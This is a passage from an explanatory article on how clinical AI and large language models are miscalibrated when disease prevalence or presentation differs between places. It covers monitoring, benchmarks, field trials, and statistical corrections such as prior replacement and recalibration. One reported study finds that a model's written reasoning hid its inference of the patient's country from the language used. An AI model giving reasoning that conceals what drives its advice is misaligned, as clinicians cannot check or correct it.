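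A run of bad luck can also push the total over the limit. Raising the limit makes such false alarms rarer but delays real alarms. Simply repeating a significance test has the same problem. At the usual 5% level, a test run every day for a year would raise an alarm on about 18 days even if nothing had changed.

Because patients' outcomes are known late, some hospitals and researchers monitor the inputs instead. The Toronto team compared patients from the latest 14 days with earlier patients, using the model's outputs but not the outcomes. Their method found no shift when they treated the pandemic as one long period, but it found one in April 2020, during the first wave.

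Input monitoring can also detect changes that the AUC does not show. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) found that when COVID-19 reached a group of hospitals near Toronto, the AUC of a chest X-ray classifier hardly changed, but a test on the images and outputs detected the shift. The classifier had a fixed list of 14 findings, and it could still rank patients well for those 14 while the hospitals treated many patients with a new disease.

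However, the method needs many images. In an experiment that increased the share of men among the patients, the test never detected the change with 500 images, and with 4,000 it detected it only when the share rose by 40%. A small hospital might take months to collect that many X-rays.

Many changes in the inputs are also harmless. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) followed a model at a general hospital in Western Australia through 24 quarters. They compared the current values of each input with those in the training data, using an index on which anything above 0.25 counts as a large change. The index for the patient's main complaint was above 0.25 in all but one quarter, yet in 2018 the model was still forecasting about as well as retrained versions. An alarm set at 0.25 would therefore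 have gone off long before there was much to fix, and would have kept going off for years.

Some harmful changes leave the inputs looking normal. In the earlier invented example, the findings stayed just as common but became weaker evidence of appendicitis.

When an alarm sounds, someone has to find the cause. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) discusses using a second AI system to grade a clinical system's output. If clinicians begin to disagree with the grades, the cause could be the grading system, the clinical system or a new mix of patients. The article also warns that switching off a system that catches urgent cases may remove a safeguard.

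Few hospitals interpret such charts yet. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, monitoring in radiology often consists of occasional audits, incident reports and informal comments from users. Users' comments can at least come quickly. At the University of Michigan, nurses complained that the sepsis model was producing too many alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts within four weeks of admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

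## Do large language models escape the problem?

The 1981 argument may seem not to apply to large language models, because they learn from text about patients in almost every country, while the Leeds program's percentages came from patients in one hospital. They also are not limited to the Leeds program's seven diagnoses. Users can add facts that the Leeds form had no room for, such as the patient's country, the season and any current outbreak.

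Large language models may not escape the problem, because they learn from medical text that comes disproportionately from a few rich countries and was not written to measure how common diseases are. A hospital cannot look up the prevalence figures a model has absorbed and replace them. The training text also stops at some date. A model whose text ended while Delta was the dominant variant would have overrated loss of smell as a sign of COVID-19 under Omicron, unless someone supplied newer information.

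### Counting documents instead of patients

*Counting Clues* (Pu, 2025) describes a diagnostic program that uses only word counts. The program looks up how often a disease and the patient's findings occur together in Dolma and RedPajama, two large collections of text that developers use to train language models, and combines these frequencies much as the Leeds program did. On diagnosis questions, this method could match a language model. The result shows that the frequencies in language models' training text are enough to answer many such questions, though it doesn't prove that the models work the same way.

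The number of documents about a disease can be a very poor guide to the number of patients. Suppose a collection has 2,000 documents about a rare disease that doctors like to write about and 1,000 about a common one, while a clinic sees 50 patients with the common disease for every one with the rare disease. Odds estimated from the documents would be 2 to 1 in favour of the rare disease, when the true odds are 1 to 50. The estimate is wrong by a factor of 100, which is far larger than the differences in appendicitis between the European databases.

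Researchers can get some idea of the frequencies implicit in a model's output by having it invent patients. In 2024, Zack and colleagues had GPT-4 write case descriptions for a range of diseases and compared the patients' sex and ethnicity with American data. The model exaggerated real differences between groups. A doctor who relied on such a model could overestimate the risk in the group most associated with a disease and underestimate it in everyone else. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the study examined which groups get a disease, not how common it is in a particular place.

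*Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) used newer models to simulate whole populations answering a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 24. The simulated people scored 2.8 to 5.5 points too high in every demographic group that could be compared with American survey data. Simulated patients are therefore a bad source of prior probabilities for depression. The error may be smaller in diagnosis, since asking a model to fill in a depression questionnaire for an imaginary person may make it more likely to portray that person as ill.

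Models can also be wrong when they state which diseases are endemic in a place. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) includes an answer from Google's MedGemma 27B about a possible infection in Hawaii. A British infectious-disease registrar agreed with the model's first choice, leptospirosis, but pointed out that it had called dengue, hantavirus and melioidosis endemic in Hawaii, where they hardly occur.

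*Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) found that models often had difficulty recalling how common things are, and recommended putting the figures in the prompt. Earlier models could fail even when given the figures. In *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023), GPT models answered a standard problem about a positive mammogram with the frequency of breast cancer instead of the probability of cancer after the test. Current models do the arithmetic easily, but they still need the right figure for how common the disease is.

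### Tests on regional disease

Several tests suggest that models have learned a good deal about diseases outside rich countries. *Beyond English benchmarks* (2026) tested four models on published case reports, 219 of which concerned tropical diseases in Brazil. All four did at least as well on the tropical cases as on the full collection, in both Portuguese and English. In Portuguese, OpenAI's o3-mini diagnosed 60.6% of the tropical cases correctly, compared with 55.8% overall, and DeepSeek-R1 diagnosed 60.1%, compared with 54.1%. Tropical diseases may be easier to recognise in a case report, because doctors tend to publish striking cases.

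Results from Africa were less favourable, but they are older. *AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024) collected 15,275 questions from 16 African countries and tested 30 models. GPT-4o was the most accurate on the experts' multiple-choice questions, at 79%, almost nine points below its score on questions from the American medical licensing exam. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 5.6 points lower on the African questions than on the American ones.

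Unfamiliar diseases are only one possible reason for the gap. Another is that the African questions were harder. Trainees had written most of the questions that named an African place, and perhaps made them easier, which may be why models did better on these than on the others. Newer GPT models did much better than older ones, so these scores don't show how well the models of late 2026 perform.

The TRINDs questions deal more directly with tropical and infectious diseases. Researchers wrote them by listing each disease's symptoms, finding places where it was common, and making up a patient from one of those places (*A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, 2024). In *Contextual Evaluation of Large Language Models for Classifying Tropical and Infectious Diseases* (2024), Asiedu, Tomasev and colleagues tested models on 52 of these patients, covering 50 diseases. Of two Google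 models that are now obsolete, Gemini Ultra named the right disease 61.5% of the time and MedLM Medium, a medical model, 47.9%. Gemini Ultra also scored higher than a group of experts answering without reference books.

Gemini was right 46.8% of the time with symptoms alone, about 15 percentage points less than when it also had the patient's location, risk factors, age and sex. Accuracy fell when Asiedu and colleagues changed the location to San Francisco, but they still counted the original tropical disease as the right answer. A good doctor would also consider that disease less likely in a patient from San Francisco, so the fall shows that the model used the location, but not whether it gave the location the right weight.

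#### Why exam questions can't settle the matter

Nearly every disease in the TRINDs set occurs once, so a rare disease is as common in the test as malaria. In a clinic, prevalence can decide the diagnosis. Suppose disease A is 20 times as common as disease B, and a patient has findings that are three times as frequent in B as in A. The odds are 20 to 3 in favour of A, a probability of 87% if these are the only two possibilities. An examiner who wrote the question with B in mind would mark A wrong, so a model that ignored prevalence and answered B would get full marks but misdiagnose most such patients in the clinic.

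*IyàwóBench* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) came closer to local frequencies by basing 200 invented patients with fever on the statistics of 1,200 real visits to health centres in Oyo State, Nigeria. None of the six models it tested advised on-the-spot treatment for a patient who needed urgent referral. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model that referred every patient would have the same perfect safety score. The reported margin of error implies that about 100 of the 200 patients needed urgent referral, which must be far more than in an ordinary clinic.

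OpenAI's HealthBench, which tests models on conversations about health, has a global-health section. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), this section tests whether a model adapts its advice to places with different resources, customs and diseases. Adapting to each of these is a separate ability, so a model could earn credit for leaving out a scan that a village clinic can't provide and still be wrong about which diseases are common there.

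### Changing only the location

A more direct test changes the country and keeps the patient the same. Munira and Kabir (2026) ran such a test in *Does Country Matter?*, using records from a Bangladeshi community survey of chronic kidney disease, a lasting loss of kidney function. They kept the 156 people whom two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, had both classified correctly, 65 with the disease and 91 without. They then replaced Bangladesh in the prompt with each of 25 other countries.

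Qwen3 still identified all 65 patients with kidney disease when the prompt named China, India or Spain, but it identified 59 when the prompt named Finland and only 50 when it named Norway or Iceland. Mistral's results barely changed, except that it diagnosed kidney disease in 20 of the 91 people without it when the prompt named the United Arab Emirates.

Kidney disease is more common in some countries than in others, so some change would be reasonable, but these changes did not match the actual rates. Tonga, Mauritius and the Maldives have relatively high rates, yet Qwen3 identified fewer patients when one of those countries was in the prompt (53 to 55) than when Finland was, where the disease is rarer.

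The study's design makes Bangladesh look better than it should. The sample included only people the models had correctly classified as Bangladeshi, so any change of answer had to be a mistake. But this cannot explain the difference between Finland and Norway. A more serious limitation is that both models are far weaker than the best ones available in 2026, which may handle such information better.

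In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) tested a more capable model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026. The patient was an invented 38-year-old with two weeks of headache, blurred vision and morning nausea. Wong described the symptoms in six languages, with and without a sentence placing the patient in the United States, and ran each version 30 times.

| Language of the description | Advised emergency room, no location given | Advised emergency room, patient in the US |
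|---|---|---|
| English | 30% | 40% |
| Arabic | 30% | 90% |
| Chinese | 20% | 97% |
| Spanish | 13% | 70% |
| Hindi | 0% | 73% |
| Japanese | 0% | 47% |

With the English description, placing the patient in Tokyo lowered the figure from 30% to 7%, and placing them in Mumbai lowered it to zero. The model rated the symptoms about equally severe in every language. Wong concludes that the model infers the country from the language and follows that country's customs, such as going to a clinic first in Japan. The model's written reasoning did not mention location, so a doctor reading it would not have noticed the inference.

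Wong's explanation fits the first column fairly well, but not the second. Every patient in the second column has the same symptoms and is in the same country, yet the share sent to the emergency room still ranges from 40% to 97%. Language must also have affected the advice in some other way. The experiment covers only one case, so the pattern could be different for chest pain or a child's fever. It also concerns where a patient should go, which depends on the local health system as well as on how common each disease is.

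### What happened with real patients?

The largest field studies come from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, runs GPT-4o in the background while a clinician types notes, and shows a red alert if it detects a serious problem. Penda adapted the tool to local diseases, Kenyan guidelines and its own rules. After clinicians complained, Penda stopped the tool from asking for tests the clinics did not have.

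Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits, comparing clinicians who had an AI decision-support tool with clinicians who did not. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. When staff phoned the patients about a week later, 3.8% in that group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

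A later randomised trial at Penda, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured patient outcomes. It enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the data were consistent with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. Experts judged the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans to be better with the tool.

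The trial offers little information about local disease frequencies. Only 59 patients received a malaria drug, and the share who received one without a positive test was about the same in both groups. Some of the tool's benefits may have little to do with geography. A Nairobi clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that it had helped her catch a possible heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home.

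Clinicians also have to distinguish good advice from bad. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) found that in 8% of visits, the tool fully removed a risk in the clinician's original notes. But clinicians took up its helpful and harmful suggestions at different rates, and the study recommended local safeguards.

#### A dry season in Kano

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) is more informative about local disease because the researchers tested the patients themselves. At two clinics in Kano, a city in northern Nigeria, health workers wrote a plan for each of 660 patients and revised it after reading a language model's comments. A physician then examined and treated each patient without using either plan. The model's comments therefore could not affect the patients' outcomes, but the researchers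 could compare both plans with the physician's and with laboratory results.

The model's prompt named Kano, listed the available tests and included the clinics' rules, such as testing for malaria only if nothing else explained the fever. But it did not mention that the study took place in the dry season, when malaria is uncommon.

| | Patients with an abnormal result | Health worker ordered a test | Health worker ordered a test after the model's comments | Physician ordered a test |
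|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 2.6% | 54.4% | 50.4% | 24.0% |
| Urinary infection | 4.2% | 7.6% | 11.6% | 4.0% |
| Anaemia | 10.9% | 9.1% | 14.5% | 4.5% |

Health workers tested most often for malaria, the rarest of the three conditions. After the model's comments, they planned slightly fewer malaria tests, but half the patients still had one on their plan. They also added 27 anaemia tests, which seemed sensible because anaemia was the most common of the three, but only one was positive. Testing 27 patients at random would have found about three cases, so the model does not seem to have picked out the right patients, though with so few tests this could be chance.

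The physicians' lower testing rate was not ideal either. They ordered tests for only nine of the 15 patients who had malaria, while the unaided health workers ordered them for 13. The right amount of testing depends on the cost of a test and the danger of missing a case, as well as prevalence.

Part of the difficulty came from the health workers' notes. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the physician's description of the patient instead, its advice on tests moved closer to the physician's decisions, but a large gap remained.

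The result also depended heavily on who judged the plans. When academic physicians read the records of 59 selected patients, the share of plans in which they found errors fell by about 16 percentage points after the model's comments. The physicians who had examined those patients saw no significant improvement. This is a reason for caution about the 2025 Nairobi study, whose reviewers also judged care from written records.

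#### Pakistan and Rwanda

A trial in Pakistan had a more impressive result, but it used written cases instead of real patients. According to LUMS, the Lahore university whose researchers ran it, doctors using GPT-4o had an average diagnostic reasoning score of 71%, compared with 43% for those using conventional resources. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that all the doctors were first trained to use language models. The trial shows that trained doctors can benefit greatly from a model, but it could not measure whether patients recovered or whether the model's diagnoses matched how often each disease occurs in a Pakistani clinic.

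In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) compared five models' answers with those of local clinicians, using 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers in four districts of Rwanda. These questions are closer to everyday practice than exam questions because they come from the people who see the patients. They may still over-represent puzzling cases, since health workers have less reason to ask about familiar ones.

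### What can local data correct?

Telling a model the season can correct its prior probability. Suppose a rapid malaria test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 95%. If 2.6% of a clinic's fever patients have malaria, as might happen in the dry season, a patient who tests positive has a 34% chance of having it. If 30% have malaria, in the rainy season, that chance is 89%. A clinician might give malaria drugs in both cases because the disease is dangerous, but in the dry season should keep looking for another cause.

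A surveillance report can also give the model information about an outbreak that began after its training text ended. It helps less with differences in presentation. If local doctors tick "guarding" too readily, or most patients have already taken medicine, the report will probably not include that, and the model will give the findings the wrong weight.

Local guidelines mainly correct the advice given after a diagnosis. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) notes that diagnostic thresholds and approved drugs vary between countries, and that models trained mostly on American medical text may follow American practice. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) describes a similar problem in a test on African health care, where medical models kept recommending Western treatments even when local doctors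 would have prescribed something else.

A model given local information may still use it badly. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI* warns that a model may stick to outdated knowledge from its training or rely too much on a flawed document. The second error could be serious. The Tanzanian hospital's register put malaria at 61% of fevers, when the true figure was under 2%. For a patient whose findings have a likelihood ratio of 3, a model that accepted the register and calculated correctly would put the probability of malaria at 82% instead of about 5%.

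Developers can also build local frequencies into the training cases. *Aletheia* (2026), an offline system, covers 50 conditions chosen for East Africa and weights them by their estimated incidence there. But the weights run only from 3 to 5, while real frequencies can differ a hundredfold or more. Malaria and cerebral malaria, one of its less common complications, are both among the most heavily weighted conditions. Such weights may help a system learn about dangerous diseases, but they cannot be used as prior probabilities.

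Bayes' theorem provides a simple test of whether a model weighs prevalence properly. If researchers double the prior odds in the prompt and change nothing else, the odds in the model's answer should double. None of the location experiments ran this test. Munira and Kabir recorded yes-or-no answers, Wong recorded where the model sent the patient, and Asiedu and colleagues counted correct diagnoses. The field studies in Nairobi and Kano did not compare prompts with and without local information, so they cannot show how much that information contributed to the tools' performance.

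## How can a system be adjusted to a new population?

How much of a diagnostic system from elsewhere a hospital can correct depends on what it knows about its own patients. It could rebuild the system using data from local patients, but few hospitals have enough patients with confirmed diagnoses. Many know only roughly how common each disease is, and some do not know even that.

### Replacing the prior

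The cheapest correction needs only the prevalence of each disease, both in the training data and among the new patients. It is valid if presentation is the same in both places. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive it from Bayes' theorem. At the old hospital, the frequency of findings x in disease i is:

P_old(x | i) = P_old(i | x) × P_old(x) / P_old(i)

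The same equation holds at the new hospital with the new figures. If presentation has not changed, the left-hand sides are equal, and setting the right-hand sides equal gives:

P_new(i | x) = P_old(i | x) × [P_new(i) / P_old(i)] × [P_old(x) / P_new(x)]

The last factor is the same for every disease, so it isn't needed. Multiplying each disease's old posterior by the ratio of its new prevalence to its old one, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%, gives the new posteriors.

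In the earlier example, appendicitis had a prevalence of 16.8% at home (the six German departments) and 40.5% abroad (central and eastern Europe). For a patient with the findings, the home program gives 38% for appendicitis and 62% for everything else. Multiplying each figure by its prevalence abroad divided by its prevalence at home (40.5/16.8 and 59.5/83.2) gives 92 and 44. Rescaling these to total 100% gives 67% for appendicitis, which is correct if only the prevalence differs between the two places. Apart from the prevalences, the rule needs only the program's output, so it works for a neural network as well as for a table of percentages.

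Saerens and colleagues tried this kind of adjustment on three public sets of medical records. They trained neural networks on 50 patients from each of two groups, then tested them on sets where one group made up only 20% of the patients.

| Records | Correct, no adjustment | Correct, true prevalence supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 67.4% | 78.3% |
| Breast cancer | 91.3% | 92.6% |
| Liver disorders | 68.0% | 79.1% |

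The correction took only a line of arithmetic and produced gains of eleven points. For diabetes and liver disorders, it removed most of the harm done by the mismatch in prevalence, but the networks still did no better than a program that put every patient in the more common group, which would have been right 80% of the time. Saerens and colleagues also created the shift by leaving out patients from a single collection, so the way each disease presented stayed the same by design. Godau and colleagues did much the same with their 30 imaging tasks, and also found that adjusting for the new prevalence led to better decisions.

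The correction does harm when its assumption is false, as in the earlier example of family doctors who referred patients based on the findings.

#### Programs with local frequencies

Some programs are built to use local disease frequencies. In GIDEON, a commercial program for infectious diseases, the user enters the country where the patient caught the illness, and the program combines that country's disease frequencies with the patient's findings to produce a ranked list. This is useful for a doctor in Boston whose patient has just returned from Laos with a fever, because experience of treating fevers in Boston is a poor guide to their causes in Laos. But risk also varies within a country. A country can have malaria in its lowlands and none in its capital, and a traveller who stayed in hotels has a lower risk of leptospirosis than a rice farmer.

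InterVA uses much coarser settings. It assigns causes of death from *verbal autopsies*, interviews in which relatives describe a dead person's last illness, usually where no doctor certified the death. The user sets malaria and HIV to "high", "low" or "very low" for the area, and the program changes the prior probabilities of those causes. Its other probabilities, including how often each symptom occurs with each cause, came largely from panels of doctors and stay the same everywhere.

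The three levels are easy to choose between, but real malaria frequencies can differ a hundredfold. The method is also somewhat circular, because researchers often use InterVA to find out how many people die of malaria in an area, and they first have to choose a malaria level for that area.

Before leading the development of InterVA, Peter Byass built a system from local records. He chose a method based on Bayes' theorem partly because diseases vary geographically and users could insert data suited to their locality (Byass, 1990, *Microcomputer Support for Health Care Delivery in The Gambia*). The records came from a walk-in clinic at the British Medical Research Council's laboratories on the Gambian coast. During 1987, staff circled each patient's complaints and treatment on a one-page form, in consultations that mostly lasted less than a minute. They recorded about 1,000 patients a month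 to cover both the rainy and the dry season.

Byass used 10,000 of the 13,212 records to build the system and kept the rest for testing. The system recommended treatments and referrals instead of naming diseases, because health workers needed to know what to do. A later prototype drew on further Gambian sources, took the season into account, and ran on a solar-powered portable computer.

In a test on 500 of the unused records, the system recommended everything the clinic had given in 76% of the patients whom the clinic had not referred, though it often added something. In 89 of the 500 cases (18%), it left out a referral, a malaria drug or an antibiotic that the clinician had chosen. Some of these omissions may have been reasonable. A senior clinician reviewed 61 similar disagreements from another sample without knowing that they were disagreements. His choices matched the system's in 25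 cases and the original clinician's in 20.

Byass did not compare the system with a version built on foreign data, so the test does not show that local data improved it. In the Swedish dyspepsia study, which included that comparison, local figures helped. Data from a nearby clinic can also be unsuitable if the clinic sees different patients. The Gambian records came from a clinic on the edge of a town, staffed mainly by physicians and without maternity services, while the system was for rural health centres that had few trained staff and saw pregnant women.

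### Estimating prevalence without diagnoses

A hospital that does not know its prevalence can try to work it out from the system's own output. Suppose a system has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and it flags 38% of the patients at a new hospital. Those flags include 80% of the people who have the disease and 10% of those who do not. If the prevalence is p, then:

0.38 = 0.80p + 0.10(1 − p)

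Solving this gives p = 0.28/0.70, or 40%. Nobody had to diagnose a single patient. The general formula is:

prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The method needs a fair number of patients because the division magnifies chance variation. The margin of error on the 40% is about four percentage points with 1,000 patients and about 14 with 100. The margin also grows as the system gets weaker, and a system no better than guessing provides no information because the denominator is zero.

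The method fails under presentation shift. Suppose 40 of every 100 patients at the new hospital have the disease, and the system's sensitivity there is 60% instead of 80%. The system flags 24 of the 40 patients with the disease and six of the 60 without it, or 30% of all patients. With sensitivity still set at 80%, the formula gives a prevalence of 29% instead of 40%. If the hospital then replaces the prior with that estimate, the system gives unflagged patients an 8% chance of disease, although 23% of them have it.

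The correction can also fail when the estimate of prevalence is accurate. In the earlier example of a presentation shift, the formula would put the prevalence at 40%, which is almost exactly right, but the corrected program would still overstate the risk for patients with the findings.

#### Expectation-maximisation

Counting flags discards information, because a patient with a 51% chance of disease counts the same as one with 99%. The *expectation-maximisation* method that Saerens and colleagues proposed uses the probabilities themselves:

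1. Start with the prevalence in the training data.
2. Correct every new patient's probability for the current estimate of prevalence, using the rule for replacing a prior.
3. Average the corrected probabilities. The average is the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose the home program is used abroad, where only prevalence differs. The findings occur in 36% of patients there, compared with 27% at home, so the average probability is higher than the 16.8% prior. The first round raises the estimate to 19.5%, the second to 22% and the third to 25%. It takes about 25 rounds to reach 40%, because one set of findings with a likelihood ratio of 3 provides little information about each patient. Five rounds were enough in Saerens and colleagues' simulations, where 20 measurements separated the two groups much better. The process settles because each round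 makes the observed outputs more probable under the estimated prevalence.

On the three sets of medical records, where the true prevalence was 20%, the method's estimates averaged 24.8%, 18.0% and 24.6%, while counting flags gave 31.3%, 26.2% and 21.5%. Correcting the networks with the method's estimates raised accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3% for diabetes and from 68.0% to 75.7% for liver disorders. This was most of the gain that correcting with the true prevalence would have given.

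Saerens and colleagues found that the number of new patients made little difference to the estimates, even with only 100. But their figures are averages over ten runs, so they don't show how much single runs varied, and a hospital has only one sample. Among 100 patients with a true prevalence of 20%, the number with the disease could easily be from 12 to 28, so even perfect diagnoses would leave that much doubt about the prevalence.

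The method also depends on reasonably accurate probabilities, so the Leeds program, which could count the same evidence twice, would be a poor candidate. In 2020 Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar found that the method did very well against newer methods if they first calibrated the classifier on data from its original setting. Lipton and colleagues developed a version of flag counting that works even when the classifier's outputs are badly calibrated. Both approaches assume that the way each disease presents has not changed.

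Saerens and colleagues recommend testing whether prevalence has changed before correcting for it, because an unnecessary correction can slightly reduce accuracy. Their test compares how well the old and new prevalences explain the system's outputs. In simulations with a training prevalence of 50%, it detected every change of ten percentage points or more in all ten runs and gave no false alarms when prevalence stayed the same. But a presentation shift can also trigger the test, and the hospital would then correct for prevalence when the change was in how the disease presents.

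*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* relaxes the assumption by treating each disease as a mixture of unknown subtypes whose proportions can change. That would suit the earlier example of the spectrum effect, in which two hospitals saw different proportions of early and advanced appendicitis. The evidence comes from artificial data and aerial or satellite images, not from patients. The method also needs detailed findings. If a hospital observes only that 36% of patients have a sign, it cannot work out the proportions of four kinds of patient from that number. Changing the proportions of subtypes also cannot account for doctors who use the word "guarding" differently.

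### Using local diagnoses

Even a few confirmed diagnoses can help correct the flag-counting method, because they can be used to estimate the system's sensitivity at the new hospital. In the example above, replacing the old 80% with the true 60% brings the estimated prevalence back from 29% to 40%. But with 50 confirmed cases, the measured sensitivity could easily be anywhere from 46% to 74%, giving a prevalence between 31% and 56%. With 200 cases, the prevalence range narrows to between 35% and 46%.

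Datta, Fiksel and colleagues developed this idea for verbal autopsies in 2020. They used a small set of local deaths with known causes to estimate how often a program mistakes one cause for another, then corrected the program's totals for the whole area. When there are few deaths with known causes, the corrected totals stay closer to the program's original ones. This method gives a health ministry better totals, but it does not by itself give the right cause for each person.

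A hospital that needs better decisions for individual patients can start with the threshold, as tuberculosis programmes do. This changes who gets flagged and leaves the printed probabilities as they were. Correcting the probabilities as well requires *recalibration*, usually with a formula that has two adjustable numbers:

ln(new odds) = a + b × ln(old odds)

The intercept, a, raises or lowers every patient's odds by the same factor. The slope, b, makes all the predictions more extreme if it is above 1 and less extreme if it is below 1. With two possible diagnoses and b fixed at 1, the formula makes the same kind of adjustment as replacing the prior, except that the hospital chooses a based on its own patients' outcomes.

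Recalibration can correct for some presentation shifts. In the appendicitis example, where the likelihood ratio abroad was 1.5 instead of 3, the right values are a = 0.20 and b = 0.36. With these values, the program would correctly give a probability of 51% for patients with the findings and 35% for the others, compared with 67% and 25% when only the prior was replaced.

Recalibration adjusts the program's probabilities to reflect how little the findings reveal, but it cannot make the findings more informative. The ranking of patients does not change, so the AUC stays at 0.575.

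A formula for predicting heart disease in Americans was successfully adjusted for use in China. In 2004 Jing Liu and colleagues tested the formula, which came from the Framingham study in Massachusetts, on about 30,000 Chinese adults. Among the men with the highest predicted risk, it predicted a rate of 20%, but the actual rate was 3%. It still ranked people almost as well as a formula built from the Chinese data, and replacing the American averages with Chinese ones corrected most of the error. This was prognosis rather than diagnosis, but a diagnostic system can also rank patients well while giving them the wrong probabilities.

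The more numbers a hospital changes, the more diagnosed patients it needs. These are rough figures for a hospital like the one abroad, where 40% of patients have appendicitis:

| Adjustment | Diagnosed patients | What they provide |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | 250 (100 with appendicitis) | A sensitivity of 90%, give or take 6 points |
| Intercept | 100 | The average risk, give or take 10 points |
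| Intercept | 1,000 | The average risk, give or take 3 points |
| Intercept and slope | 500 | A slope between about 0.15 and 0.57 in the example |
| New weights for 36 findings | 900 (360 with appendicitis) | A bare minimum, at ten cases per finding |

The last row follows an old rule of thumb for logistic regression, which many statisticians now consider too lenient. Retraining a complex system from scratch takes far more data. The influenza networks in Pittsburgh and Utah, for example, were each trained on over 40,000 visits.

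Refitting or retraining a model can restore its discrimination, which recalibration cannot do. But with too few patients, the new weights may reflect chance and perform worse than the old ones. In 2019, Davis and colleagues published a procedure that compares updates of increasing complexity and picks the simplest one that does about as well as the best. For a small hospital, that will often be recalibration.

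More data will not help if the system cannot read it, as happened with the Utah influenza system in Pittsburgh. Wrong diagnoses in the data are worse, because the hospital would be adjusting a good system to fit errors. The Tanzanian hospital, for example, greatly overdiagnosed malaria, so recalibrating a system to its diagnoses would have made the predicted risk of malaria too high.

### Sharing information between sites

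Refitting a system to local data is almost impossible for uncommon diseases, because a single hospital sees too few cases. The Leeds surgical unit, for example, would need 47 years to collect 360 cases of perforated ulcer at the rate it saw them. Hospitals therefore have to share cases, as OMGE did with its worldwide database.

Pooling records is the simplest way for hospitals to borrow data from each other, but the pooled estimate can be wrong for every hospital. Suppose a sign occurs in 80% of patients with a disease at half of the hospitals and in 40% at the other half, and in 20% of patients without the disease everywhere. The sign's likelihood ratio is 4 in the first group and 2 in the second, but 3 in the pooled records. For a patient with the sign and a prior probability of 25%, the correct probability of disease is 57% in the first group and 40% in the second, but a program using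 the pooled records gives 50% in both.

A *hierarchical model* estimates a separate figure for each hospital but assumes that the figures are related. It first measures how much the hospitals differ beyond what chance would produce. It then combines each hospital's own figure with the overall average:

estimate = w × local figure + (1 − w) × overall average

The weight w rises from near 0 towards 1 as the hospital has more patients or as hospitals differ more from one another. In the simplest version, w is the variance between hospitals divided by the sum of that variance and the variance due to chance in the local figure.

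Suppose a symptom occurs in 60% of patients with a perforated ulcer on average, with a standard deviation of ten points between hospitals. At one hospital, 16 of 20 such patients (80%) had the symptom. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points in a sample that small. The hospital's own figure therefore gets a weight of 0.45, and the estimate is 69%. If 160 of 200 patients had the symptom, the weight would be 0.89 and the estimate 78%.

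For a hospital with no data, the model gives the average of 60% with a margin of about 20 points either way. This margin is wider than the six points calculated earlier for the worldwide sample because it allows for differences between hospitals.

Statisticians have developed such models furthest for verbal autopsies, because the places that most need verbal autopsies have the fewest deaths with confirmed causes. A widely used dataset covers more than 12,000 deaths from six sites in India, Mexico, the Philippines and Tanzania, all with a cause established in hospital. Researchers can build a program from five of the sites and test it on the sixth.

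Li, Wu and colleagues used a model that describes each cause of death by several typical patterns of symptoms. The patterns are the same at every site, but their proportions can differ. For example, tuberculosis deaths might show one pattern with months of weight loss and another with a short, feverish illness, and the second might be more common at one site than at another. The model can therefore account for differences in presentation without relearning the frequency of every symptom. It predicted causes of death at unfamiliar sites better than existing methods did.

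The method requires confirmed causes of death from several sites, and few clinics could run or check the model themselves. Six sites are also a small sample for judging how much places differ. If a seventh is unlike all of them, the model will pull its estimates towards an average that does not apply there. The deaths in the collection all have a hospital diagnosis, while verbal autopsies mostly concern people who died at home, perhaps after a different illness or without treatment, so a model that succeeds at a sixth hospital may not work in the villages around it.

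### Algorithms that are meant to change

The methods described so far adjust a system to one new population, but that population will keep changing. Bell, Gachuhi and Assefi (2017), in *Dynamic Clinical Algorithms*, proposed, without trial evidence, that a clinic's decision-support system should receive current surveillance data and change its advice accordingly. For instance, it would suggest a dengue test more readily in dengue season and a malaria test more readily in districts where malaria was common. The health worker would not need to know about the change.

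A series of decision-support systems for sick children in Tanzania came closer to putting the idea into practice. They guide a health worker through questions, examinations and tests, then suggest a diagnosis and treatment. They use branching rules instead of Bayes' theorem, so local frequencies affect which branches exist and how strict each one is.

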